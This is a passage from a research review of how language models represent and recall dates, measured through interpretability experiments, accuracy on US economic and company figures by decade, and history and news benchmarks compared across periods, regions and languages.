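The balance depends on the kind of fact. For political and other positions, the subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain. For sports teams it supplied 20% to 46%, so the Ronaldo question probably relies more on the direct route. The balance for individual facts also tended to be similar across models, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs. This suggests that the balance depends on something about the facts or the way people write about them, but the cause is unknown.

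### Conflicting evidence about the subject

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, reached a different conclusion about the subject while developing a way to update dated facts in a model. For 500 dated facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, the subject's vector in layers 4 to 8 was nearly the same whatever date the prompt gave, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). When they scrambled the words for the date and restored parts of the network one at a time, restoring the MLP updates to the subject in the early layers barely helped. They concluded that the model first retrieves information about the subject regardless of the date, and that the date takes effect later, at the last token.

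Both studies support a direct path from the date to the last token that affects the answer in the upper layers. The patching experiment is the better evidence about the subject's role, because it tests whether the difference between two vectors changes the answer. A high cosine similarity shows only that the difference is small, and a small difference can still matter if later layers respond to it. Restoring MLP updates could also miss information that attention brings to the subject. Park and colleagues traced one example in Llama-2, about Lionel Messi's club in 1999, and the result agrees with the patching experiment. The right answer recovered most when they restored the subject and year vectors together, especially around layers 10 to 20.

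The evidence is less settled on which layers the direct route uses. Huang and colleagues edited a model with their own method, then blocked the last token's access to the date. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the model's temporal consistency score from 74 to 23, but blocking it in layers 9 to 15, or in any later layers, had almost no effect. Niwa and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with little damage in the earliest layers and more from the middle onward. The editing may explain the difference, and so may the 100 test facts, whose changes of answer were invented. Running both experiments on the same unedited model would help settle this.

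### Years that researchers can read

Earlier work asked a simpler question: does a model's internal state contain dates at all? Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed Llama-2 the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and news headlines. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts a date from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector:

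predicted date = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the vector, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true dates that the formula accounts for. On examples held back from the fitting, R² for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 was 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, 0.89 for the release date of a work and 0.75 for the date of a headline. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 0.79, 0.79 and 0.56.

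These probes read a date that the model associates with a name, such as the year Dante died, rather than a year stated in the question. The model also may not use the date that a probe reads. Researchers fit the probe to the true dates, so it may learn to infer a date from other information in the vector. For instance, if the vector encodes that someone was a Roman emperor, the probe could convert that into an approximate year. Even if the vector contains an explicit date, later layers may ignore it. Gurnee and Tegmark give the same warning.

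To show that a model uses a date, researchers have to change the date inside the network and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with one MLP neuron in the smallest Llama-2. Setting it to different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in the vectors of OLMo2-7B that affects verb tense after phrases such as "In 1960 there". Swapping the values along that direction between two prompts could change "was" to "will". They were studying the year that a model takes to be the present, rather than the year in a question. Both experiments show that a date inside the network can affect what the model writes, but neither shows how a model picks Ronaldo's club.

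### Limits of the evidence

The evidence for the two-route account comes from English prompts about the years 2010 to 2020, all in one format with the year first. Word order matters because each token can receive information only from the tokens before it. In "Who did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the year comes after "Ronaldo" and can't affect its vector, so the subject route can't work as described. The direct route could still work, but Niwa and colleagues did not test such questions.

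These experiments provide little evidence about earlier decades. Park and colleagues went back only to the late 1990s, and the probes covered older dates only as facts about names. Govindan and colleagues found their year features using questions about 2020 to 2024. When they tested questions going back to 2009, disabling those features had less effect the further the year was from 2020 to 2024. A model may therefore handle a question about 1955 with different features, or with weaker ones.

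All these results except those from the probes also come from small models, with at most about 8 billion weights. The probes were run on models with up to 70 billion. Patching and knockout require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't run them on most of the commercial models available in December 2026.

Niwa and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't explain why a model sometimes names the person's club from a different year. The model may not know the answer, it may favour a more frequent one, or the year may have too little effect on the vectors. When Park and colleagues disabled the temporal heads in Llama-2, the model more often favoured a South Korean president from the wrong year, especially close to a change of president. A weakened year signal can therefore cause such errors, but it may not cause the ones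 that users see.

Patching could help separate these explanations. Researchers could find facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another, then copy the vectors that carry the year from the successful run into the failed one. If the model then answered correctly, it had stored the fact, but the year in the failed run had not selected it.

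## Accuracy on economic and company figures, decade by decade

Government statistics work well for measuring how recall varies by period. Agencies publish a figure for every quarter, often going back to the 1940s, so researchers can ask the same question about 1955 and 2015 and measure how far each answer is from the official figure.

### Four US series since the 1940s

In the most detailed test of this kind, *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released in June 2024, for quarterly values of four US series: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the past four quarters, growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and growth in industrial production. Both growth figures are quarterly changes expressed as annual rates.

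The model had no search tool. Crane and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step and always give a single number, because it had often answered earlier prompts with a range or not at all. They ran each query ten times and averaged the answers. The table shows the root mean squared error against the revised values, in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
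|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Errors were much smaller for recent decades in all four series, though the improvement wasn't steady. The 1940s figures for unemployment and GDP are based on very little data, because the official quarterly GDP series begins in 1947 and the monthly unemployment series in 1948.

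Crane and colleagues caution that the economy was more volatile in the early decades, which would increase the model's errors for those decades even if its memory were equally good throughout. The larger errors may therefore not mean that the model remembers early decades worse because the web contains less text about them. Suppose that a model knows only the average growth rate and answers 3% for every quarter. If growth is typically 1 point away from 3% in one decade and 4 points away in another, the errors are four times as large in the second decade, although the model knows equally little about both. Dividing each decade's error by the standard deviation of the series in that decade would make the comparison fairer.

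Volatility probably explains only part of the larger errors in the early decades, because it wouldn't push the errors in one direction for a whole decade. Estimates of industrial production growth averaged 3.95 points too low for the 1950s and 0.82 points too high for the 2010s. Inflation estimates averaged 0.98 points too high for the 1970s and 0.06 points too high for the 2010s. The model therefore probably recalls the early decades less well, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table.

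### Why smooth series are easier

Claude's GDP estimates followed booms and recessions but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. Its estimates of industrial production missed almost all of these short-term swings.

Unemployment rarely changes by more than a few tenths of a point in a quarter, so a model that doesn't remember one quarter's figure can get nearly the right answer from a rough idea of the quarters around it. If unemployment was 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.2% in three successive quarters, the average is right for the middle one. The same method can be far off for GDP growth. If growth was 1%, 5% and 0%, the average is 2%, which is 3 points too low for the middle quarter.

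The way agencies define each series also affects the size of the errors. Four-quarter inflation changes smoothly because each figure shares three of its four quarters with the next. GDP growth is stated at an annual rate, which is roughly four times the growth in the quarter itself, so the errors are also about four times as large. The GDP error of 1.07 points in the 2010s is equivalent to an error of about 0.27 points in a quarter's actual growth.

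Stock index levels also change gradually, which makes recall of them look more impressive. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests from *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing levels to within 1%. However, the index usually moves by less than that in a day.

### First prints mixed with revisions

For US inflation, it hardly matters whether a model gives the first published figure or the revised one. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) found that revisions between the first and latest values from 2000 to 2026 had a standard deviation of only 0.10 percentage points. Revisions to GDP growth were far larger, so a model that confuses the two versions can be badly wrong.

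Crane and colleagues asked Claude for both versions of GDP growth and compared its answers with the published figures for 1980 to 2019. They looked for the weighted average of the two published figures that best matched the model's estimate:

estimate ≈ a × first print + (1 − a) × revised value.

A model that always gave the version requested would have a weight of 1 on that version and 0 on the other. With prompts for the revised value, the best weights were 0.41 on the first print and 0.59 on the revised value. With prompts for the first print, they were 0.66 and 0.34. If growth was first published as 2% and later revised to 3%, these weights give about 2.6% for the revised value and 2.3% for the first print. Requesting the revised value instead of the first print therefore moves the answer in the right direction, but by only about a quarter of the difference between the two published figures.

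Crane and colleagues suggest that the model mixes the versions because much of its training text doesn't make clear when it was written or which version it describes. That fits the earlier evidence about undated facts, but two other explanations could produce the same weights. First, the mixing could come from averaging ten runs. If the model gave 3% in six runs and 2% in the other four, the average would be 2.6%, although no single answer was a blend. Second, the model may retain only a rough sense of how strong the economy was and generate a number to match. Its estimate would then correlate with both published figures even if it had memorised neither.

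The model was often more accurate about first prints than about revised values. For the 2010s, its error was 0.55 points for first prints and 1.07 for revised values, possibly because online news reports concentrate on the first release. The pattern was the same for the 1960s, 1970s and 2000s but reversed for the 1980s and 1990s. A user who asks for the current official figure for GDP growth in 2014, for example, may therefore be asking for the version that the model recalls less accurately.

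### Neighbouring quarters mixed together

A model could also blend the right quarter with the quarters around it, which would explain why its GDP estimates are so flat. To test for this, Crane and colleagues asked for first prints again but told the model not to use data from any later quarter. They then calculated two quantities for each quarter t:

recall error in t = actual growth in t − the model's estimate for t,

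surprise in t + 1 = actual growth in t + 1 − the professional forecast made in t.

The forecasts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. Suppose growth is 2% this quarter, forecasters expect 2% next quarter, and the actual figure next quarter is 5%. A model that recalls only this quarter should give 2% for this quarter's growth, while one that mixes in the next quarter will give a higher figure. The test uses the surprise, which is the gap between the actual figure and the forecast, instead of next quarter's growth itself because a model could legitimately predict the expected part from what people knew at the time.

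In a simple comparison, Crane and colleagues found no relationship between the surprises and the recall errors. A relationship appeared when they controlled for the forecast and for growth in the current quarter and the two before it. A 1-point surprise was then associated with an estimate for the current quarter that was 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding 2020. The relationship disappeared over the whole period with 2020 included, perhaps because the pandemic's enormous swings obscured it. They call the evidence preliminary.

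Averaging past and future values is a simpler explanation for the model's errors than superior forecasting. In slides for a June 2025 talk, Crane and colleagues considered whether the model might forecast better than the professionals, but found this implausible because it would have to use its better predictions of the future to recall the past incorrectly.

In the same regressions, with the other terms held constant, an extra point of actual growth raised the model's estimate by only about 0.23 points in 1960–1989 and 0.49 points from 1990. An analyst who relied on these estimates would see most recessions but underestimate how severe they were.

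### The most recent quarters and release dates

Recall stops improving before the end of the training text. Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors for most series roughly doubled over the year before its stated cutoff of April 2024. Each error figure covers only six quarters, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Crane and colleagues suggest that errors rise because news reports mention a statistic immediately, while books and academic papers about the period take months or years to appear.

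*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, only a date and tested whether they could recall what happened in the markets that month. Of seven models with a stated cutoff, five stopped recalling these outcomes between three and eight months before that cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave figures for quarters up to 2027, which could only be forecasts. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) report in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation for periods after its training text ends were largely inaccurate and out of date.

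Crane and colleagues also tested whether Claude knew when statistics had come out. For every day in the 60 weeks from 1 January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. that day and to name the latest month for which a figure was available. They did this ten times for each of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a figure that hadn't come out yet. No indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the days affected differed from one indicator to another.

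The model usually missed the true release date by only a few days. The employment report for December 2014 came out on 9 January 2015, but the model apparently dated it to 2 January, which would have been closer to the normal schedule. Overall, it more often made the opposite mistake, naming an old figure when a newer one was available. With a new prompt to name the newer figure if it was at least 51% sure, the model gave fewer old figures but more that hadn't yet come out. Accuracy improved for construction spending but got worse for consumer prices.

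### Company revenue from 1980 to 2022

Newspapers mention most companies much less often than they report national statistics. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies, including many that later went bankrupt or left the market. They put 197,011 questions, covering 1980 to 2022, to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They also tested GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 8,600. They counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the true figure.

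Llama-3-70B got 54.17% of companies right for 2017 but only 6.32% for 1995. All the models were more accurate for recent years, and GPT-4o showed the same trend when the error margin was changed to 5% or 20%. The trend also appeared among 430 companies with figures for every year, so it isn't caused by companies entering and leaving the market.

In 1995, US companies' regulatory filings became freely available through an online database called EDGAR. Llama's score for that year shows that public access alone doesn't make a model learn a figure. The number of other documents that repeat the figure probably matters too, as it does for other facts.

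Accuracy also differed a lot between models. Shah and colleagues fitted a regression to companies whose shares users of the Robinhood trading app held between 2018 and 2020. The regression implies that, for a company of average popularity, GPT-4o was right about 72% of the time, Llama-3-70B 54%, GPT-4o-mini 25% and Llama-3-8B 22%. GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-4o on the smaller sample.

All the models did slightly worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020, and Shah and colleagues do not establish why. The cause may be the same one that raised Claude's errors before its cutoff, since GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. Revenues also changed unusually fast after the pandemic, so a guess based on earlier years was more likely to be off by more than 10%.

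### Bigger companies and wrong figures

Models answered correctly more often about companies that were larger, had more investor attention or had more readable filings. Shah and colleagues measured the effect of size as a change in the odds, which are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table, calculated from their regressions, shows the factor by which the odds rise when a company's market value is ten times as large.

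| Model | Odds of a right figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

If Llama-3-70B has a 20% chance of being right about one company, it has about a 41% chance with a company ten times the size.

Models are more likely to give a figure for famous companies and recent years than for obscure companies and early years. Because they abstain less often, right and wrong figures can both become more common. In a random sample of 100 GPT answers about 2010, 85 contained a figure.

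Among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, the share it answered with a wrong figure, rather than abstaining, also rose for recent years. The increase was largest for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4.5 had a lower share than GPT-4o for the most recent years, although it was no more accurate overall. A figure for a large company in a recent year is therefore more likely to be correct, but users can't expect the model to abstain when it doesn't know.

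The pattern may extend beyond finance. Shah and colleagues also asked Llama-3-70B how many points Spanish football clubs had won in each season from 1980 to 2020. It did better on recent seasons and on clubs that finished near the top.

### Recalled or estimated?

A model can give a close answer without remembering the figure. If a company's revenue was $10 billion in 2016 and $12 billion in 2018, a model that remembers only those two years can answer $11 billion for 2017 and will often be within 10%. Repeating the previous year's figure would also count as right whenever revenue changed by only a few per cent. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* that repeating the previous month's value would have been right for 47% of the numerical questions in FinDendro, a test of financial facts.

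Sometimes the model's reasoning makes it obvious that a figure is an estimate, which the number alone would not show. The slides by Crane and colleagues include Claude's full answer to a question about GDP growth in the last quarter of 1945, before the official quarterly series begins. Claude cited the end of the war in August, the shift to peacetime production, and the sharp contraction in 1946. From these it estimated a range of −2% to −5%, then gave the midpoint, −3.5%.

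Asking the same question several times can help show whether a figure is reliable. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's ten answers agreed closely for unemployment and inflation but varied considerably for industrial production, which it recalled worst. Disagreement suggests that a figure may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because a model can make the same estimate each time. Asking about a quarter when the series suddenly jumped or reversed is more informative, because the model can't easily estimate the figure from neighbouring quarters.

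### Results from newer models

Much newer models can recall an irregular series almost perfectly. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for the University of Michigan's monthly index of US consumer sentiment. For dates between July 2014 and December 2025, the model's root mean squared error was 0.09 index points. Guessing the previous month's value gives an error of about 4.2 points over nearly the same period, so the model can't have been interpolating. When Lin and colleagues gave it a month's economic data and headlines but not the date, its estimates were off by 2.2 points on average. The model had evidently memorised the index month by month. The Federal Reserve study had not found such memorisation of GDP growth in Claude Sonnet 3.5.

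Company earnings are a harder test. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. An answer counted as right if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. The table compares accuracy on earnings published before each model's financial knowledge began to fade with accuracy on those published after it had levelled off.

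| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.33% | 31.33% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 51.67% | 25.33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.33% | 29.67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.67% | 13.67% |

Many of the right answers in the last column are probably lucky estimates, since a company's past earnings are a good guide to its next ones. If GPT-5.6-Sol could also estimate 31.33% of the earlier figures correctly, the correction for guessing implies that it knew about 82% of them. The real share may be a little lower, because the earlier earnings were probably easier to estimate. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that Li and colleagues used for comparison, also did about 9 points worse on the later ones.

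Accuracy depends heavily on the model, even for large companies and recent quarters. On the earlier earnings, Qwen3.8-27B was right about a fifth of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol almost nine times out of ten, although all four models came out in 2026.

Small open models seem to remember which years were good or bad for GDP rather than individual quarters. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave seven models from 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first published estimate of GDP growth was above or below 2%. The score is the chance that a model rates a random strong quarter as more likely to be strong than a random weak one, so guessing averages 0.5.

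Period-trained models that couldn't have known most of the outcomes still scored as high as 0.64, because they could use general associations with dates and eras. Six of the seven ordinary models clearly beat a series of period-trained models that had never seen the outcomes. The ordinary models scored 0.70 to 0.82 on comparisons of the same quarter in different years, such as the second quarters of 2009 and 2014, but only 0.53 to 0.62 on comparisons of quarters within the same year. Too few years contained both strong and weak quarters to show whether these models remember any individual quarter.

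Investment returns are also erratic, and models can recall some of them. *MemTrial* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only a date and asked for the returns on several asset classes. Their answers correlated with the true returns for dates before their cutoffs, but hardly at all for later dates.

These newer results mostly cover recent years. The earnings questions concern the past few years, the sentiment index starts in 2014, and the GDP test starts in 2000. For economic figures from the 1940s to the 1980s, the Claude Sonnet 3.5 measurement still seems to be the best available. Current models may recall those decades much better, but nobody appears to have repeated the test.

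## Accuracy on events, rulers and institutions, by period and region

A model that can't recall a company's revenue for a given year can often get close by estimating it from nearby years. Estimating works less well for names, because giving the previous president instead of the right one is a wrong answer. General knowledge can still produce a right answer in some cases. For example, a model that has no information about a particular Stone Age settlement can safely answer that it had no written laws.

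Most tests of this kind used models from 2023 to 2025.

### Societies from the Stone Age to the nineteenth century

HiST-LLM covers by far the longest period. Hauser and colleagues took its roughly 36,000 facts from Seshat, a databank about more than 600 past societies. Most concern the years between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. One question is whether the Parthian Empire had a hereditary elite between 41 and 226 CE. The answer is "present", because a few great families regularly held high office. An answer is "inferred" when there is little direct evidence. For example, ritual fasting in Tokugawa Japan is "inferred absent", partly because a dictionary of Shinto mentions it only once, among mountain ascetics.

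In August 2024, Hauser and colleagues tested seven models on the questions. Each prompt included four worked examples and an instruction to reason briefly before answering. Balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A model might know a society well and still confuse "present" with "inferred present", because the difference depends on how Seshat's researchers judged the evidence. Hauser and colleagues therefore also scored the models on "present" and "absent" alone, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.2%. Corrected for guessing, this is 26.4%, almost the same as its corrected score with four options. GPT-4-Turbo's corrected score fell from 28.0% to 20.0%. So confusion about the quality of the evidence doesn't explain most of the errors.

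The published prompts also contain a flaw that may have lowered the models' scores. The general instructions say that B means "absent", but in the questions B means "inferred present". The worked examples follow the lettering in the questions, so the models probably did too in most cases.

Scores varied by subject and period. By subject, GPT-4-Turbo's scores ranged from 38.6% on social mobility to 50.1% on legal systems. The table shows balanced accuracy for selected periods.

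| Period | Questions | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–8000 BCE | 34 | 42.9% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 349 | 55.3% | 40.7% | 45.1% |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 464 | 53.5% | 48.6% | 45.0% |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 1,830 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 42.6% |
| 1–500 CE | 3,570 | 45.5% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 7,343 | 43.8% | 43.0% | 38.5% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 6,604 | 38.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |

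### Recall or obvious absences?

The models were most accurate about ancient history, particularly from 8000 to 3000 BCE, according to *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, a news release from Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the researchers work. Oddly, they did worst on the period with the most surviving text.

The early questions may be easier because many of the features they ask about did not yet exist anywhere. One worked example asks whether a society of 7800 to 7200 BCE had written fiction. The answer is "absent", and the justification only gives the date of the first cities, thousands of years later. A model can answer this correctly without knowing anything about the society.

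Balanced accuracy offers some protection against this, because always answering "absent" earns only 25%. But that holds only if all four answers occur. For 10,000–8000 BCE there are just 34 questions, and three of the seven models scored exactly 33.3%. A program that always gave the same answer would get this score if only three of the four answers occurred:

(100% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 33.3%.

The confidence intervals for these three scores, 33.3% to 50.0%, fit this explanation. Hauser and colleagues calculated them by scoring random samples of the questions. If a sample lacked one of the three answers, the same program would score 50%. The chance level for this period is therefore probably 33.3%, and three of the models did no better.

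A model could raise its scores for other early periods with a cleverer shortcut, answering "absent" for anything that requires writing, metal or a government and "present" for everything else. In a very early period, this rule might get every "present" and "absent" right and every "inferred" answer wrong. The model would then score (100% + 100% + 0% + 0%) / 4 = 50% without recalling any facts about particular societies, which is not far below GPT-4-Turbo's 55.3% for 8000–6000 BCE. The rule stops working once some societies have writing and others don't.

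GPT-4o's results are consistent with this. It favoured the "inferred" answers more than the other models did, so it may often have chosen "inferred absent" when the correct answer was "absent". For 8000–6000 BCE it scored 40.7%, hardly better than its 39.7% for the most recent period.

The high early scores are therefore poor evidence that models recall ancient societies better. But obvious absences probably don't explain the whole trend, because GPT-4-Turbo's score also fell by 5 points from 1000–1500 CE to 1500–2000 CE, long after writing and metal had become common. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the complexity of more recent data. Stanford AIMS Lab has released the models' answers to individual questions, so researchers could check how much of the trend a simple rule would reproduce.

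### Office-holders and events since 1985

Tests of recent decades show no such advantage for earlier years. Kim and colleagues generated their questions from databases that list who held a position, with start and end dates. The questions covered national leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of organisations, and the researchers chose names likely to appear in most models' training text. The models had to write the answer themselves, so a blind guess would almost never be right.

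Kim and colleagues compared closed-book accuracy for different spans between 1985 and 2025. Accuracy on national leaders rose gradually up to 2010, with a noticeable jump in 1990–1995 in all eight models. Kim and colleagues attribute the jump to better coverage of those years in the training text, but the leaders in the questions also change from one span to the next, so the names from 1990–1995 may just be easier. When the researchers added athletes and organisations, accuracy peaked in 2010–2015 and dropped in 2020–2025.

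Accuracy on news events was fairly steady until the end of the period covered by the models' training text. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries and the world as a whole. They had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 17,370 questions in English from the news articles cited in Wikipedia's lists of notable events for each year.

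DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers. In a sample of 200, it agreed with a human marker 88.5% of the time. It was a little stricter, accepting 53.0% of the answers compared with the human's 58.5%, so the reported scores may be slightly too low.

The models were about equally accurate on events from 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, but much less accurate on those from 2023–2025. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o overall, but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. GPT-4.1 evidently had information about more recent events but was not much better at recalling older ones.

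Neither test compares decades before 1985, so they can't show whether models know the office-holders of the 1950s as well as those of the 1990s.

### Naming, dating and ordering

A model may correctly name who held a post but get the date wrong. On Kim and colleagues' Wikipedia questions about current facts, such as who was president of Italy, GPT-4o gave the right answer 73.9% of the time, but gave both the right answer and the right start date only 48.8% of the time.

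Other questions were about who led the host country during a given Olympics. To name the president of the host country during the 24th Summer Games, a model has to identify these as the 1988 Games in Seoul and recall that Roh Tae-woo was president of South Korea. On questions that gave only the number of the Games, GPT-4o scored 90.4%, GPT-4 57.1% and GPT-3.5 33.8%. GPT-4o could often name the right leader without being given the year, at least for such prominent leaders.

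Models got some answers wrong because they failed to use stored knowledge. In a comparison of prompting methods on the Olympic questions, GPT-4 scored 67.2% with the ordinary prompt and 93.9% with worked examples that listed successive office-holders and then picked the right one. The same examples cut GPT-3.5's score from 63.1% to 15.2%. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages raised GPT-4o's score from 79.3% to 89.9% but lowered GPT-4's to 35.4%. Some of the passages described the wrong Games.

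Questions about dates and sequences can be much harder. For *HistoryBankQA*, Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta (2025) extracted more than 10 million dated events from Wikipedia in ten languages and turned them into several kinds of question. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in English.

| Task | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Give the date of an event | 48.8% |
| Give the year of the previous edition of a recurring event | 82.5% |
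| Say which of two time spans began first | 84.1% |
| Put a list of events in order | 40.3% |
| Choose the right order from several options | 65.9% |
| Say whether a given order is right | 55.6% |

The 82.5% for recurring events is probably a poor measure of recall. One question is when the election before Iran's 2008 legislative election took place. A model that has learned that these elections are four years apart can subtract four from 2008. Llama-3-8B, the weakest model tested, scored 65% on recurring events but 12% on dates.

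The score for dates is low partly because the events are obscure. One question asks for the release date of the first omnibus volume of the manga *Goodnight Punpun*. Many answers also include a month and day, and Mandal and colleagues required an exact match, so a model that knew only the year would apparently get no credit. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) instead asks for the day, month and year in separate tasks, which shows whether a model knows part of a date or none of it.

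Ordering several events gives a model more chances to make an error. If it has a 70% chance of knowing each of three unrelated dates, it has only about a 34% chance of knowing all three. Rough dates are often enough to put events in order, but GPT-4o scored only 55.6% when judging a given order, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These scores can't show whether a model failed to recall the dates or failed to compare them. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) separates the two by first asking a model for the year of each event and dropping every event that the model dates wrongly. If the model then puts the remaining events in the wrong order, it has failed to use dates that it can recall.

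Some newer models also make mistakes about chronological order. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models Poland's school-leaving exam in history. One question was which of three quoted documents was the oldest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 got full marks in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 got it right once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The models had identified the documents correctly, so the mistakes were in dating or ordering them.

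### Differences between regions

In HiST-LLM, GPT-4-Turbo scored highest on Latin America (49.2%) and lowest on Oceania (38.0%). It scored 46.3% on North America, 44.4% on Europe and 42.6% on sub-Saharan Africa. Europe's middling score is surprising given how much historians have written about it. That coverage may not help much, because the Seshat questions cover the same kinds of specialised detail for every region.

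Differences in the periods the questions cover may also distort the comparison. People settled Oceania later than the other regions, so its questions probably come mostly from later centuries, on which the models did worse overall. Latin America's questions include some about Mexico before 2000 BCE. A fairer comparison would use questions from the same period in each region.

The gaps were much larger for recent news. Almeida and colleagues found that accuracy was at least 20 points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States, and up to 41 points lower for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The gaps were nearly as large for events before 2023, so differences in the models' training cutoffs don't explain them.

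Accuracy on events before 2023 rose with the size of a country's economy. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with population was only 0.15. This fits the evidence that models learn facts better when they appear more often in the training text, since rich countries probably get more online coverage than poor countries with similar populations.

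The figures for individual countries are less certain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has only 31 English questions about events before 2023, which gives a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points. Wikipedia listed 3,843 events for the United States and 185 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the American questions probably include more minor events, and the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

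Weaker models also had more trouble with national history in the Polish exam. Six of the eight models scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, got 91.7% on Polish history and 97.6% on world history. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had almost no gap, but they were so close to full marks that the exam may have been too easy to reveal one.

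### Differences between languages

Almeida and colleagues also translated questions about 16 countries into a main local language. For 10 of the countries, the average difference from English was under 3 points. The models therefore seem able to recall most of what they have learned about an event in either language.

Accuracy fell sharply when models were asked about Ethiopia in Amharic or Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin. Translation errors may explain part of the drop, because DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and expected answers and may have made more mistakes in languages with little training text. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it declined to answer more often. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more accurate in the local languages than in English.

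Scores vary much more between languages in HistoryBankQA, where GPT-4o gave the right date for 36.6% of events in Italian, 48.8% in English, 52.5% in Hindi and 65.9% in Portuguese. Mandal and colleagues built each set from a different language's Wikipedia, so the questions also differed, and the Portuguese ones may be about better-known events. *TiEBe* is the better test of language because it uses the same questions in both versions.

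### School exams and expert questions

The same model can score very differently on two history tests. Hauser and colleagues note that GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. Its plain accuracy on HiST-LLM was only 53.0%. Both tests have four options per question, so the format can't explain the difference. The HiST-LLM questions are more specialised and cover far more societies.

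High scores can also come from contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training text. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, the March 2026 comparison, reports that scores collapse on uncontaminated questions and on global rather than Western history, as they do on open-ended questions. It concludes that historical reasoning is still beyond frontier models. However, these causes are hard to separate, because a test of non-Western history may also be harder or less contaminated.

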